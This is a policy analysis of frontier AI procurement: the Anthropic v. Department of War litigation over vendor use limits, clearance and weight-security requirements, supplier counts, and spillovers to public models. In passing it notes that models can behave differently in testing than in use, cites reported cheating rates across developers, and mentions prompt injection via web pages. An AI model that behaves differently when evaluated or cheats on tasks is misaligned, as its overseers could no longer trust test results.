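| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

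The March ruling was a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure while a case continues. It also suspended Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

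In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's written case was a four-page memo. Its lawyers had since dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that the law on defence systems gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and that the record contained no discussion of less drastic measures, which the law required him to consider.

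The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result, mainly because the 2018 law is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

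Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law covers only deceptive, intentionally subversive acts because it lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress didn't mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

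On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse relied on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

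For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. A developer can criticise the Pentagon's terms in public with some protection from the courts. But if it refuses to sign those terms, it may be excluded from other companies' Pentagon work as well as losing its own contract.

### The damage and the growth

In its filings in San Francisco, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100%. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

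By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It was more cautious in its prospectus. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning there that it "may experience material revenue losses". Nolan reported that Anthropic also warned of "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome of the litigation.

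Anthropic's revenue nevertheless kept growing rapidly. When the dispute broke out, the company was on course to earn at least $18 billion in 2026. If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, the loss would be about a sixth of that, but only about 9% of what Anthropic actually earned in the first nine months. Fast growth evidently made the threat easier to withstand.

That growth doesn't show that the designation was harmless, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without it. The injunction also suspended the harshest measures after four weeks. A smaller developer, or one without a court order, might have had to give in.

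Some of the damage to Anthropic goes beyond what the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* (2026). A contractor that uses Claude only for commercial work has no legal duty to stop, but may find it simpler to buy one model for everything. Other vendors have reason to worry too. The trade association CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

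Anthropic may have refused, despite the stakes, because it valued the two limits at more than the expected loss. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's position was that dropping them would erode the purpose for which its founders had created the company. Anthropic may also have expected the courts to block the harshest measures. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on the day of the announcement, it already told customers that Hegseth lacked the authority to stop contractors from using Claude for other work.

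### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January instruction covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the eight agreements for classified networks that the Pentagon announced in May presumably allow any lawful use.

OpenAI said it had nevertheless kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions about people. Its contract permits any lawful use and refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and weapons. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems, and involve employees with security clearances.

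In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and called it an out-of-date assessment. OpenAI's arrangement could give it more practical control than Anthropic had, since a company that runs its own filters can block a request, whereas the monitoring in Claude Gov could not intervene. It is unclear how much the filters block, given that the military had asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates".

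This makes the Pentagon's choice of partner rather odd. The D.C. Circuit majority worried that a vendor's restrictions might make a model fail during an operation. Live filters could cause such a failure more directly than a written promise that the vendor can't enforce. The Pentagon may have cared less about the technical risk than about who had the formal right to decide, and OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's wording on that point.

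Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The demand has also spread beyond defence. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. A developer that refused such terms everywhere would give up both civilian and military sales, although these are still small compared with its private business.

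### Should a vendor have a veto?

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a company's terms of service. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made this case after the August ruling, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

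The limits also raise a practical worry, because an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If officials can't inspect how a model works, they have to trust the company that trained it, and they no longer trusted Anthropic.

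Pentagon officials denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But it might still object to the precedent, because the next vendor could ask for more limits.

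Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operational decisions. Its two exceptions covered broad areas of use and, to its knowledge, hadn't affected a single mission. It couldn't stop a model that was already running, and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The company also argued that it knew better than its customer where Claude was unreliable, much as an aircraft manufacturer might refuse to certify a plane for a manoeuvre it hadn't tested. (The comparison to aircraft is not Anthropic's.)

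The word "veto" covers several different powers. When a flat ban on one kind of use is written down before the sale, commanders know what the product is for and can buy something else for the rest. An exception that requires a phone call does give the vendor a part in individual operations, and the government had good reason to object to it. Anthropic's control over future versions falls between these two. Testing can catch some unwelcome changes before the military installs a version, but a model can behave differently in testing and in use.

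The Pentagon could have met most of these concerns by declining to buy from Anthropic, though not the concern about Claude in contractors' products. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its vendor. How far the government may go beyond that is a harder question, but the accountability argument gives little support for cutting a company off from commercial customers with no connection to the military.

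### Ways to make a limit last

**Limits set by law.** A contract that allows any lawful use leaves the law as the only limit, so a ban enacted by Congress would still apply. Because the ban would bind every vendor's models equally, no developer would lose business to a more permissive rival. It would also answer the accountability argument, because elected representatives would have made the decision.

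The law would have to be specific. Parnell considered mass surveillance already illegal, while Anthropic thought AI had opened gaps in the existing rules. A useful statute might specify, for example, whether an agency can use AI to combine commercially available records about people who aren't suspected of anything. Rules on weapons are harder to write, since models keep getting more reliable. A duty to pass certain tests would probably stay useful longer than a flat ban. Congress may take years to act, and outsiders would struggle to check compliance on classified networks.

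**Limits agreed before integration.** A developer loses least by refusing a buyer's demands before it has spent anything on integration. But the buyer can still reopen limits that were agreed early. Anthropic's limits were in place from the start of the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, and the Pentagon reopened them when it wanted to use Claude on another platform. An early agreement should therefore state that its limits also apply to new networks, new versions and renewals.

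Early bargaining has a weakness too, because the buyer can also leave cheaply at that stage. In the example, a ministry that hasn't yet built the model into its systems will tolerate a limit that costs it $10 million, but not one that costs $20 million. The Pentagon has eight approved suppliers and a standing instruction to demand that vendors allow any lawful use, so it has little reason to accept a new vendor's exceptions. A developer that insists on exceptions early will often lose the contract, but it won't have spent $180 million first.

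Exit terms in a contract can make it cheaper for both sides to part. Suppose the ministry must pay the developer $120 million if a dispute over use limits ends the deal. Refusing to drop the limit would then cost the developer $100 million instead of $220 million, so it would keep a limit that it values at $150 million. It would have no reason to provoke a break-up, because it would still do better by completing the deal. In return, the ministry could get a year of continued service at a fixed price and help with moving to another model. Amodei offered something similar during the dispute, but a promise in the original contract would have been easier to rely on.

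Exit terms don't help much against threats to a developer's other sales, because a contract probably can't stop a later official from using a power that Congress has granted. Congress could narrow that power by writing Henderson's reading into the 2018 law, so that a supplier would not count as a supply chain risk just for openly refusing a contract term. The government could still decline to buy, and could still exclude a supplier that hid something in its product.

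An independent standing panel with security clearances could arbitrate disputes about whether a particular use breaks a limit that both sides accept, replacing the phone call to the vendor. In an emergency, the operation could go ahead, and the panel would review it afterwards and order compensation or a change in practice if the use had broken the limit. The panel would have to receive the record of the model's actions, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and often wouldn't have known there was anything to dispute.

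Arbitration would have done little to resolve the February 2026 argument, because the two sides disagreed about whether the limits should exist at all. In the dispute over the January operation, a neutral account of what the Anthropic executive had asked, and why, might have cleared up a misunderstanding before it became part of the case for a blacklist. The panel would also need members whom both sides trust, but the government decides who gets a clearance.

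## Setting entry requirements and counting the suppliers left

The government controls clearances, so it also decides which developers can compete for sensitive work. Strict requirements keep out companies that can't protect a security-grade model. But meeting them costs money, and as that cost rises, a tier of a given size can support fewer suppliers.

### Clearances, owners, staff and computers

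A developer that serves classified customers needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that the company as a whole may handle classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the developer and explain why the work requires access to classified information. According to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, common reasons for rejection include having no obvious need for access and bidding for work that doesn't require access before the contract is awarded. A new company therefore has to find a customer willing to sponsor it before it has the clearance that would help it win classified work.

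The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles these clearances, publishes no average waiting time, saying too many variables affect it. Paperwork is one of them. In 2024, JD Supra reported that DCSA was rejecting 70% of the sponsorship packages for initial and upgraded clearances, and that these packages went through 2.5 rounds on average. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, but that is only one case.

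Under US rules, a company also can't hold a facility clearance while a foreign investor could use its influence to reach classified information. If the investor's stake is small, a board resolution denying the investor access to that information may be enough. If the investor controls the company, cleared American citizens may have to vote its shares. Several frontier developers have raised money from funds owned by foreign governments, so they have to take this rule seriously. The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, also bars the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with waivers only case by case (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

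Employees need their own clearances. In the last quarter of 2025, contractors' staff waited 227 days for Top Secret clearance and 156 days for Secret, according to DCSA figures in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance?* (2026). Those figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases. The government-wide figures for that quarter were 205 days for Top Secret and 104 for Secret, but Jones points out in *DCSA Processing Times* that officials later changed the Secret figure to 92 without mentioning the revision. Another guide on the same site, *What DCSA Actually Does*, cites a December 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate. But the number of open cases has fallen, from roughly 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to about 101,000 in early 2026.

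At that pace, an engineer who applied for Top Secret clearance when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would probably have received it after Mythos 5.2 came out. The government doesn't charge companies for the investigations, so the main expense is paying engineers while they wait. A developer that hires 100 engineers at $500,000 a year each and can't use them for 227 days spends about $31 million on their salaries. It loses much less if they can do useful unclassified work.

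Finally, the developer needs accredited rooms and equipment. It also needs an authorisation to operate, in which an official accepts the risk of running a particular system on a government network. The developer can avoid much of the construction by renting space in an approved cloud, although the cloud company may sell a competing model. The 2026 defence act requires officials who authorise cloud services to meet set timelines. That should make the wait more predictable, but the developer still has to do the same work.

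No official estimate of the total cost to a frontier developer seems to be public. A tier for banks and power companies may require very little of this spending, since Glasswing and Daybreak run outside classified networks.

### Protecting the weights

None of these approvals was created for AI, and a capable thief could still steal a cleared company's model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

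| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
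| SL5 | One of the best such agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5, so the last step is likely to be by far the most expensive for the defender. The report also lists 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer that encrypts its servers but doesn't stop a bribed employee from copying the files has defended against only some of these methods.

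Stronger security can also slow research. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. This makes experiments easier but would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. The first edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, therefore calls for data-centre standards that developers can update and that preserve as much productivity as possible.

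Congress has started to put similar requirements into law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, with stricter requirements where theft or tampering could do more damage. At the strictest level, contractors must provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. The framework covers weights, source code, training data and development methods, and applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI. A developer probably can't comply by guarding only the copy on the classified network, because the same weights, or very similar ones, may also be on its ordinary servers.

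The law requires the Pentagon to weigh these benefits against the cost of slowing AI development. It doesn't specifically mention the number of suppliers that would remain. It sets a deadline of mid-June 2026 for a status report but none for the framework itself.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the requirements will apply to suppliers through defence contract rules and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's existing scheme for checking contractors' security. But on 13 July the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, which had been due in November, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. A developer deciding whether to enter in late 2026 therefore knows roughly what kind of security the law requires, but not what compliance will cost or when it will be required. Companies that can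 afford to prepare anyway may gain from the uncertainty. The law firm Freshfields argued in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that contractors who invested early in meeting previous defence security rules had gained a competitive advantage by doing so.

### How many suppliers can break even

Suppose a restricted tier earns its suppliers a combined $1.5 billion a year, before the cost of qualifying. If they share it equally, the number that can break even is $1.5 billion divided by the yearly cost per supplier, rounded down. Five suppliers can break even if qualifying costs each of them $300 million a year, but only two can if it costs $600 million, because a third would reduce each share to $500 million.

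| Yearly cost of qualifying | Suppliers if they share equally | Suppliers if the leader takes half |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 10 | 6 |
| $300 million | 5 | 3 |
| $600 million | 2 | 2 |

The yearly cost should include a share of one-off spending. A secure data centre that costs $800 million to build and lasts four years adds $200 million a year, before interest. If it also costs $100 million a year to run, the total is $300 million a year. Price competition can reduce the number of suppliers further. If it cut the tier's yield to $1 billion a year, only three suppliers could cover that cost.

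But a developer with $50 billion of revenue would spend some of this money anyway to protect its weights. If it would spend $400 million of the $600 million regardless, entering the tier costs it only another $200 million, and seven such developers could break even. A startup with little else to protect would face nearly the full $600 million. Strict security requirements therefore favour large developers, even if officials apply the same rules to everyone.

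With fewer suppliers, a buyer has less choice on safety. Suppose each developer's safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. With five developers, the best score will average about 83 and the second-best about 67. With two, the averages are about 67 and 33. The second-best score matters because it determines how good an alternative the buyer has when bargaining with the top-scoring developer.

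However, the requirement may also remove the weakest candidates. If the two developers that qualify always score between 50 and 100, the better one averages 83 and the other 67, the same as the best two of five unscreened developers. This happens only if the requirement selects for the kind of safety the buyer wants. A requirement for armed guards and locked server rooms may be a very poor test of alignment.

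Excluding a developer also does nothing to protect its models from theft. Assume that a developer with ordinary security has a 5% chance each year of having its model weights stolen, a strictly secured one has a 2% chance, and the thefts are independent. With five ordinary developers, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 23%. If two of them qualify for a strict tier and the other three don't change their security, it falls to 18%. If all five reach the strict standard, it falls to just under 10%. Officials who count only the two suppliers inside the tier would estimate the risk at 4% rather than 18%. The risk from excluded developers matters less if their models are too weak to be worth stealing.

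### What happened when defence suppliers merged

Defence provides the best evidence of what happens when a government has few suppliers left. In 2022 the Pentagon reported that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government, had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. Three sources supplied 90% of missiles, according to OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security* (2022).

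US defence suppliers consolidated as budgets shrank after the Cold War, though entry requirements weren't the obvious cause. In 1993, at a dinner later called the Last Supper, a senior Pentagon official, William Perry, urged executives to merge their companies. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes that the industry would have stayed intact without the dinner, and argues that other trends mattered at least as much. A restricted AI tier could also lose suppliers without any change to its rules, because a fall in the tier's yield has the same effect on entry as a rise in the cost of qualifying.

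*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) studies the effects of four large mergers. It divides Pentagon contracts from 1985 to 2001 into 97 markets and compares markets that each merger affected to different degrees. For example, Lockheed and Martin Marietta, which merged in 1995, had 22% and 5% of the contract money in guided missiles, so their merger made that market noticeably more concentrated. In weapons, Martin Marietta had 21% and Lockheed almost nothing, so the merger barely changed concentration.

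The measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. A merger of two companies with 10% each raises it by:

0.2² − (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.02

Carril and Duggan estimate that an increase of this size raised the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. The share paid through cost-reimbursement contracts rose by 5.1 points, from an average of 15%. They also checked the markets that would have been most affected by a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which regulators blocked. Those markets showed no such changes, which makes it less likely that the companies that did merge were acting because they expected easier contracts.

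Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in costs to the government, though one would expect it to have paid more as a result. Spending fell in the affected markets relative to others, and officials had to modify fewer contracts. In a separate comparison of 194 major weapons programmes, total costs at the merged companies were 1–2% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the contract data don't include unit prices, and the comparison of programmes wouldn't detect a rise in prices across the whole industry.

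Carril and Duggan's explanation is that the government was often the only buyer, and a contractor that overcharged it would suffer in later deals. This is less reassuring for AI, because the example developer gets only 4% of its revenue from the government and could manage without it. Prices might well rise more in a restricted tier with two suppliers than in a missile market with two. Public-tier prices would limit the increase, since officials can see what banks pay for similar models.

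The study didn't measure safety, so it doesn't show whether the shift towards cost-reimbursement contracts made contractors more careful or only more wasteful.

### When more bidders don't help

The government often receives a single bid even for products that many companies could supply. Kang and Miller (2021) report in *Winning by Default* that 44% of the federal procurement budget in fiscal year 2015 went to contracts with one bid. They built a model of how officials choose between searching for more bidders and negotiating with those they have, then fitted it to 6,981 contracts for information technology and telecommunications. They found that corruption and red tape explained very little of the shortage of bids.

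Skilful negotiation explained more of the low number of bids. Officials can offer terms that lead a low-cost seller to reveal itself, as with the menu of contracts described earlier, so they gain less from finding another bidder. The model predicts an average of 1.6 bids under negotiation and 4.3 in a sealed-bid auction. The sellers were also much alike, with each having, on average, a 94% chance of being the low-cost type. If the chance had been 50%, officials would have searched harder and received about 6.5 bids.

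Frontier developers probably resemble the second case more than the first, at least on safety. The cheating rates Gray Swan reported ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, so finding one more bidder could be well worth the effort. The contracts Kang and Miller studied also averaged only $364,000, and none required a new high-security data centre.

More competition can even produce worse work. Pentagon offices had to advertise contracts they expected to exceed $25,000. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) compared contracts between $10,000 and $40,000, on either side of that threshold. Advertising brought in about 60% more bids and cut prices by 6%, but made cost overruns 7% and delays 8% more likely. The harm was concentrated in services and complex purchases. It came mostly from contracts going to the extra bidders,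 who tended to perform worse, rather than from familiar companies lowering their quality.

This supports a demanding entry requirement when the buyer can't describe good work precisely in a contract, as with alignment. In the model, the cheapest policy is to advertise nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones, which would save about $104 million a year. A frontier model is a much larger and more unusual purchase than anything in the sample, but it would still be a mistake to judge a restricted tier only by how many companies apply.

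### Developers with foreign staff

Normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance. A foreign national with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, but not to Top Secret material. Frontier developers employ many foreign nationals, including some of the people who know the models best.

An alignment team of 50 people might include 20 foreign nationals. If a third of the 30 Americans have clearances, only ten people can examine a record of a model's strange behaviour on a classified network. The developer could ask those ten to reproduce the failure with invented documents on an ordinary network, where the whole team could work on it, but that won't help if the behaviour depends on the secret material itself.

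A shortage of cleared engineers may also limit the number of suppliers before revenue does. If 300 suitable people have clearances and each supplier needs 100, the tier can support three suppliers, even if its revenue could support five. A bigger budget would mostly raise those people's salaries until more people were cleared.

Protecting a developer's methods is even harder. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the know-how behind AI systems and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. Keeping foreign staff out of the server room may protect the weights, but those staff already know the methods. A broad ban, like the one the government imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, could push these staff towards employers abroad, and it would not stop a disloyal American from sharing the methods.

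A narrower rule would limit access by task. Very few employees of any nationality need to copy a full set of weights, and the developer can require two people to approve each copy. Citizenship would then matter only for work with classified material, where the law largely requires it.

### Keeping more suppliers in the market

If qualifying cost each supplier $600 million a year, five suppliers would spend $3 billion a year, twice what the tier yields. A government that wanted all five could pay the $1.5 billion difference, but reducing the cost of qualifying would be cheaper.

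**Shared secure facilities.** Suppose $400 million of each supplier's $600 million pays for secure computing, and one facility large enough for all of them costs $500 million a year. Five suppliers would then spend $500 million together and $200 million each on everything else, a total of $1.5 billion, so all five could break even. If the shared facility cost $800 million, only three could. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level, which could similarly spread the cost of developing new protections.

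A shared facility would be an attractive target, since one successful break-in might expose several developers' models. Developers would also have to trust its operator, so a rival could run it only if it couldn't see their weights. The facility protects only the copies inside it, so if developers keep training and serving the same models elsewhere, they need strong security there too.

Agencies could accept each other's approvals. If a $300 million cost consists of $100 million of work done once and four agency reviews at $50 million each, accepting a single review cuts the cost to $150 million and raises the number of suppliers from five to ten. But one careless reviewer can then let a bad system into all four agencies. Approvals also have to account for model updates. An agency could approve the building and access controls for several years and test each new version of the model separately.

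Defence ministries sometimes pay a second company, known as a second source, to make the same product from the first company's designs. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that once a single contractor runs a whole programme, the government has little choice but to keep buying from it on poor terms. A guaranteed share of sales can keep a second supplier in business. In the tier that yields $1.5 billion, that supplier would need 20% of the yield to cover a cost of $300 million, or 40% to cover $600 million.

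A second source needs the right to use the original supplier's designs, and Congress was debating those rights in late 2026. Both chambers' drafts of the next defence act would presume that the government may use suppliers' technical data for its own purposes, which can include giving the data to another contractor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that a supplier would need clear and convincing evidence to keep tighter control. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be giving a rival the weights or the training methods. Developers would strongly resist this, and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

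A different model that can do the same job is a better second source. The US Air Force did something similar in the 1980s, when it split its orders for fighter engines between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric, which made different engines for the same aircraft. The Pentagon already has some of this choice among the eight companies it has approved for classified networks, but it doesn't have eight frontier models to choose from, because some of the companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing.

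A second model is useful only if the buyer can switch to it, so the buyer's software should send requests in a common format, and the buyer should own its instructions, test questions and activity records. The buyer also needs to run the second model on real work from time to time, because two models can accept the same request and behave very differently.

Easy switching also makes it harder for a developer to insist on its safeguards. In the earlier hold-up example, the ministry would accept a use limit that cost it up to $110 million. If a portable interface cut its switching costs from $100 million to $30 million, that figure would fall to $40 million. Officials who want both competition and safeguards should make the most important safeguards a condition of entry, so that they still apply when a buyer switches suppliers.

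## Checking whether the public's models become safer too

A restricted tier can make its own customers safer without helping anyone else. A spillover is an effect of restricted-tier purchases on products sold outside the tier, and it can be helpful or harmful.

Some safety work on the restricted model automatically benefits the public one. If the two versions share the same weights, training that makes one less deceptive does the same for the other, and securing the servers that store the weights protects both. Other measures help only the restricted version, such as guarding the room that houses a ministry's copy, which doesn't protect copies elsewhere. A developer that trains a separate model for classified networks may also have to repeat the alignment work for each version.

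### When a developer shares the work

A profit-seeking developer extends an improvement to its public model if:

V > T + L

V is what a safer public model earns or saves the developer, T is the cost of adapting the work, and L is how much less tier customers would pay once everyone had the improvement.

Suppose a developer would gain $30 million (V) from adding a safety improvement to its public model. If the public and restricted tiers share a model, the cost of doing so (T) might be $5 million, and the public gets the improvement. If the tiers use separate models, T might be $50 million, and the improvement stays in the restricted tier. But if restricted-tier customers would pay $40 million extra for exclusive access to the improvement, the developer will keep it from the public even when T is $5 million, because sharing it would net only $25 million.

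Sellers sometimes hold back features that would cost nothing to include. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, studied manufacturers that damage part of their output to charge different customers different prices. IBM, for example, sold a cheaper laser printer that was essentially its standard model with extra circuitry to halve the printing speed. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, described a Sharp DVD player whose casing hid a button that was exposed on the better model.

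An AI developer could do the same. Say it has 10 security teams and 20 ordinary businesses as customers, and serving them costs nothing. A security team values the full model at 100 and a version without offensive cyber skills at 40. An ordinary business values the full model at 30 and the version without those skills at 28.

| What the developer sells | Who buys | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full model at 100 | Security teams | 1,000 |
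| Full model at 30 | Everyone | 900 |
| Full model at 88, limited version at 28 | Everyone | 1,440 |

The developer can't charge security teams more than 88 for the full version, because they could buy the limited version for 12 less than it is worth to them. Compared with the first row, each team saves 12, the businesses are no worse off, and the developer earns more. Deneckere and McAfee showed, surprisingly, that deliberately damaging a product can leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

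If the limited version were worth 80% of the full one to both groups, selling both would bring in only 920. McAfee proved that damaging a product isn't profitable if the damage removes the same proportion of its value for every customer. A seller therefore looks for a feature to remove that one group badly needs and the other hardly uses. Offensive cyber skills fit, so a developer could have a commercial motive for a restriction it also defends on safety grounds.

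Prices are one way to check whether a public model is a damaged good. A seller of damaged goods charges more for the full version, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, at the same price per token, and did so again with version 5.2. Unlike the slowdown in IBM's printer, Fable's limits also protect potential victims of cyberattacks. It would be more worrying if a developer reserved a safety feature for the restricted tier, such as better resistance to instructions hidden in web pages, because banks would pay for it and most of the public wouldn't notice it was missing.

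### Airbags and green buildings

The General Services Administration ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags for the 1985 model year, roughly one in 2,000 of the cars Americans bought that year. General Motors opposed the specification, according to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and only Ford bid. Ford adapted parts from a 1981 experiment and also offered the system to commercial fleets, as its engineers explained in *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*. Several insurers bought Tempos too.

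The government then published crash results from its airbag cars. By July 1987, these cars, including some police cars with airbags added later, had covered more than 200 million miles. *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* reported on 112 crashes in which the airbag inflated, and 103 of the drivers had minor injuries or none. The road safety agency NHTSA later counted 167 such crashes and knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate when it should have. In 1988 Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on six car lines, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988).

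Nader credited the government order with starting the competition that changed Chrysler's mind, but he had lobbied for the order and so was not neutral. A federal rule of July 1984 could also explain the change, since it required every car to have either driver's airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989 (Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004)). The government order probably did more to persuade carmakers to choose airbags over belts than to make them act at all.

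Research on green buildings handles this kind of problem better. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet green standards. Private use of LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings, also increased, even though the rules didn't bind private builders. Cities that adopt such rules may simply have residents who care more about the environment, so the study compared them with similar cities, followed them over time and used statistical methods designed to isolate the effect of the rules.

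They also found that suppliers invested more in green-building expertise. An architect who learns the standard for a new library can use it on an office block. AI testers could similarly apply what they learn in a restricted tier to public products, unless secrecy rules prevent it.

### The Orange Book and export-grade cryptography

The Pentagon published its criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. The highest rating, A1, required a mathematically specified design and close analysis of how secrets might leak. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s building an A1 system that would let one VAX computer handle material at several levels of secrecy. The system reached field tests, but Digital cancelled it in 1990 because the company expected too few sales. Export controls limited the foreign market, and ordinary customers wanted features that the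 secure version lacked.

The lower C2 rating spread much further. It required individual user accounts, control over who could open which files, and a record of security-related events. Many businesses wanted these features anyway, and suppliers could build them into ordinary products. Microsoft's Windows NT earned a C2 rating in 1995. A government that asks for the AI equivalent of A1 may therefore get a separate product that never reaches the public, or no product at all if it doesn't guarantee enough orders to pay for one.

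Export-grade cryptography had a much worse spillover. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so software companies sold foreigners versions with short, weak keys. Web servers had to support both kinds. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but much of the old code stayed in use.

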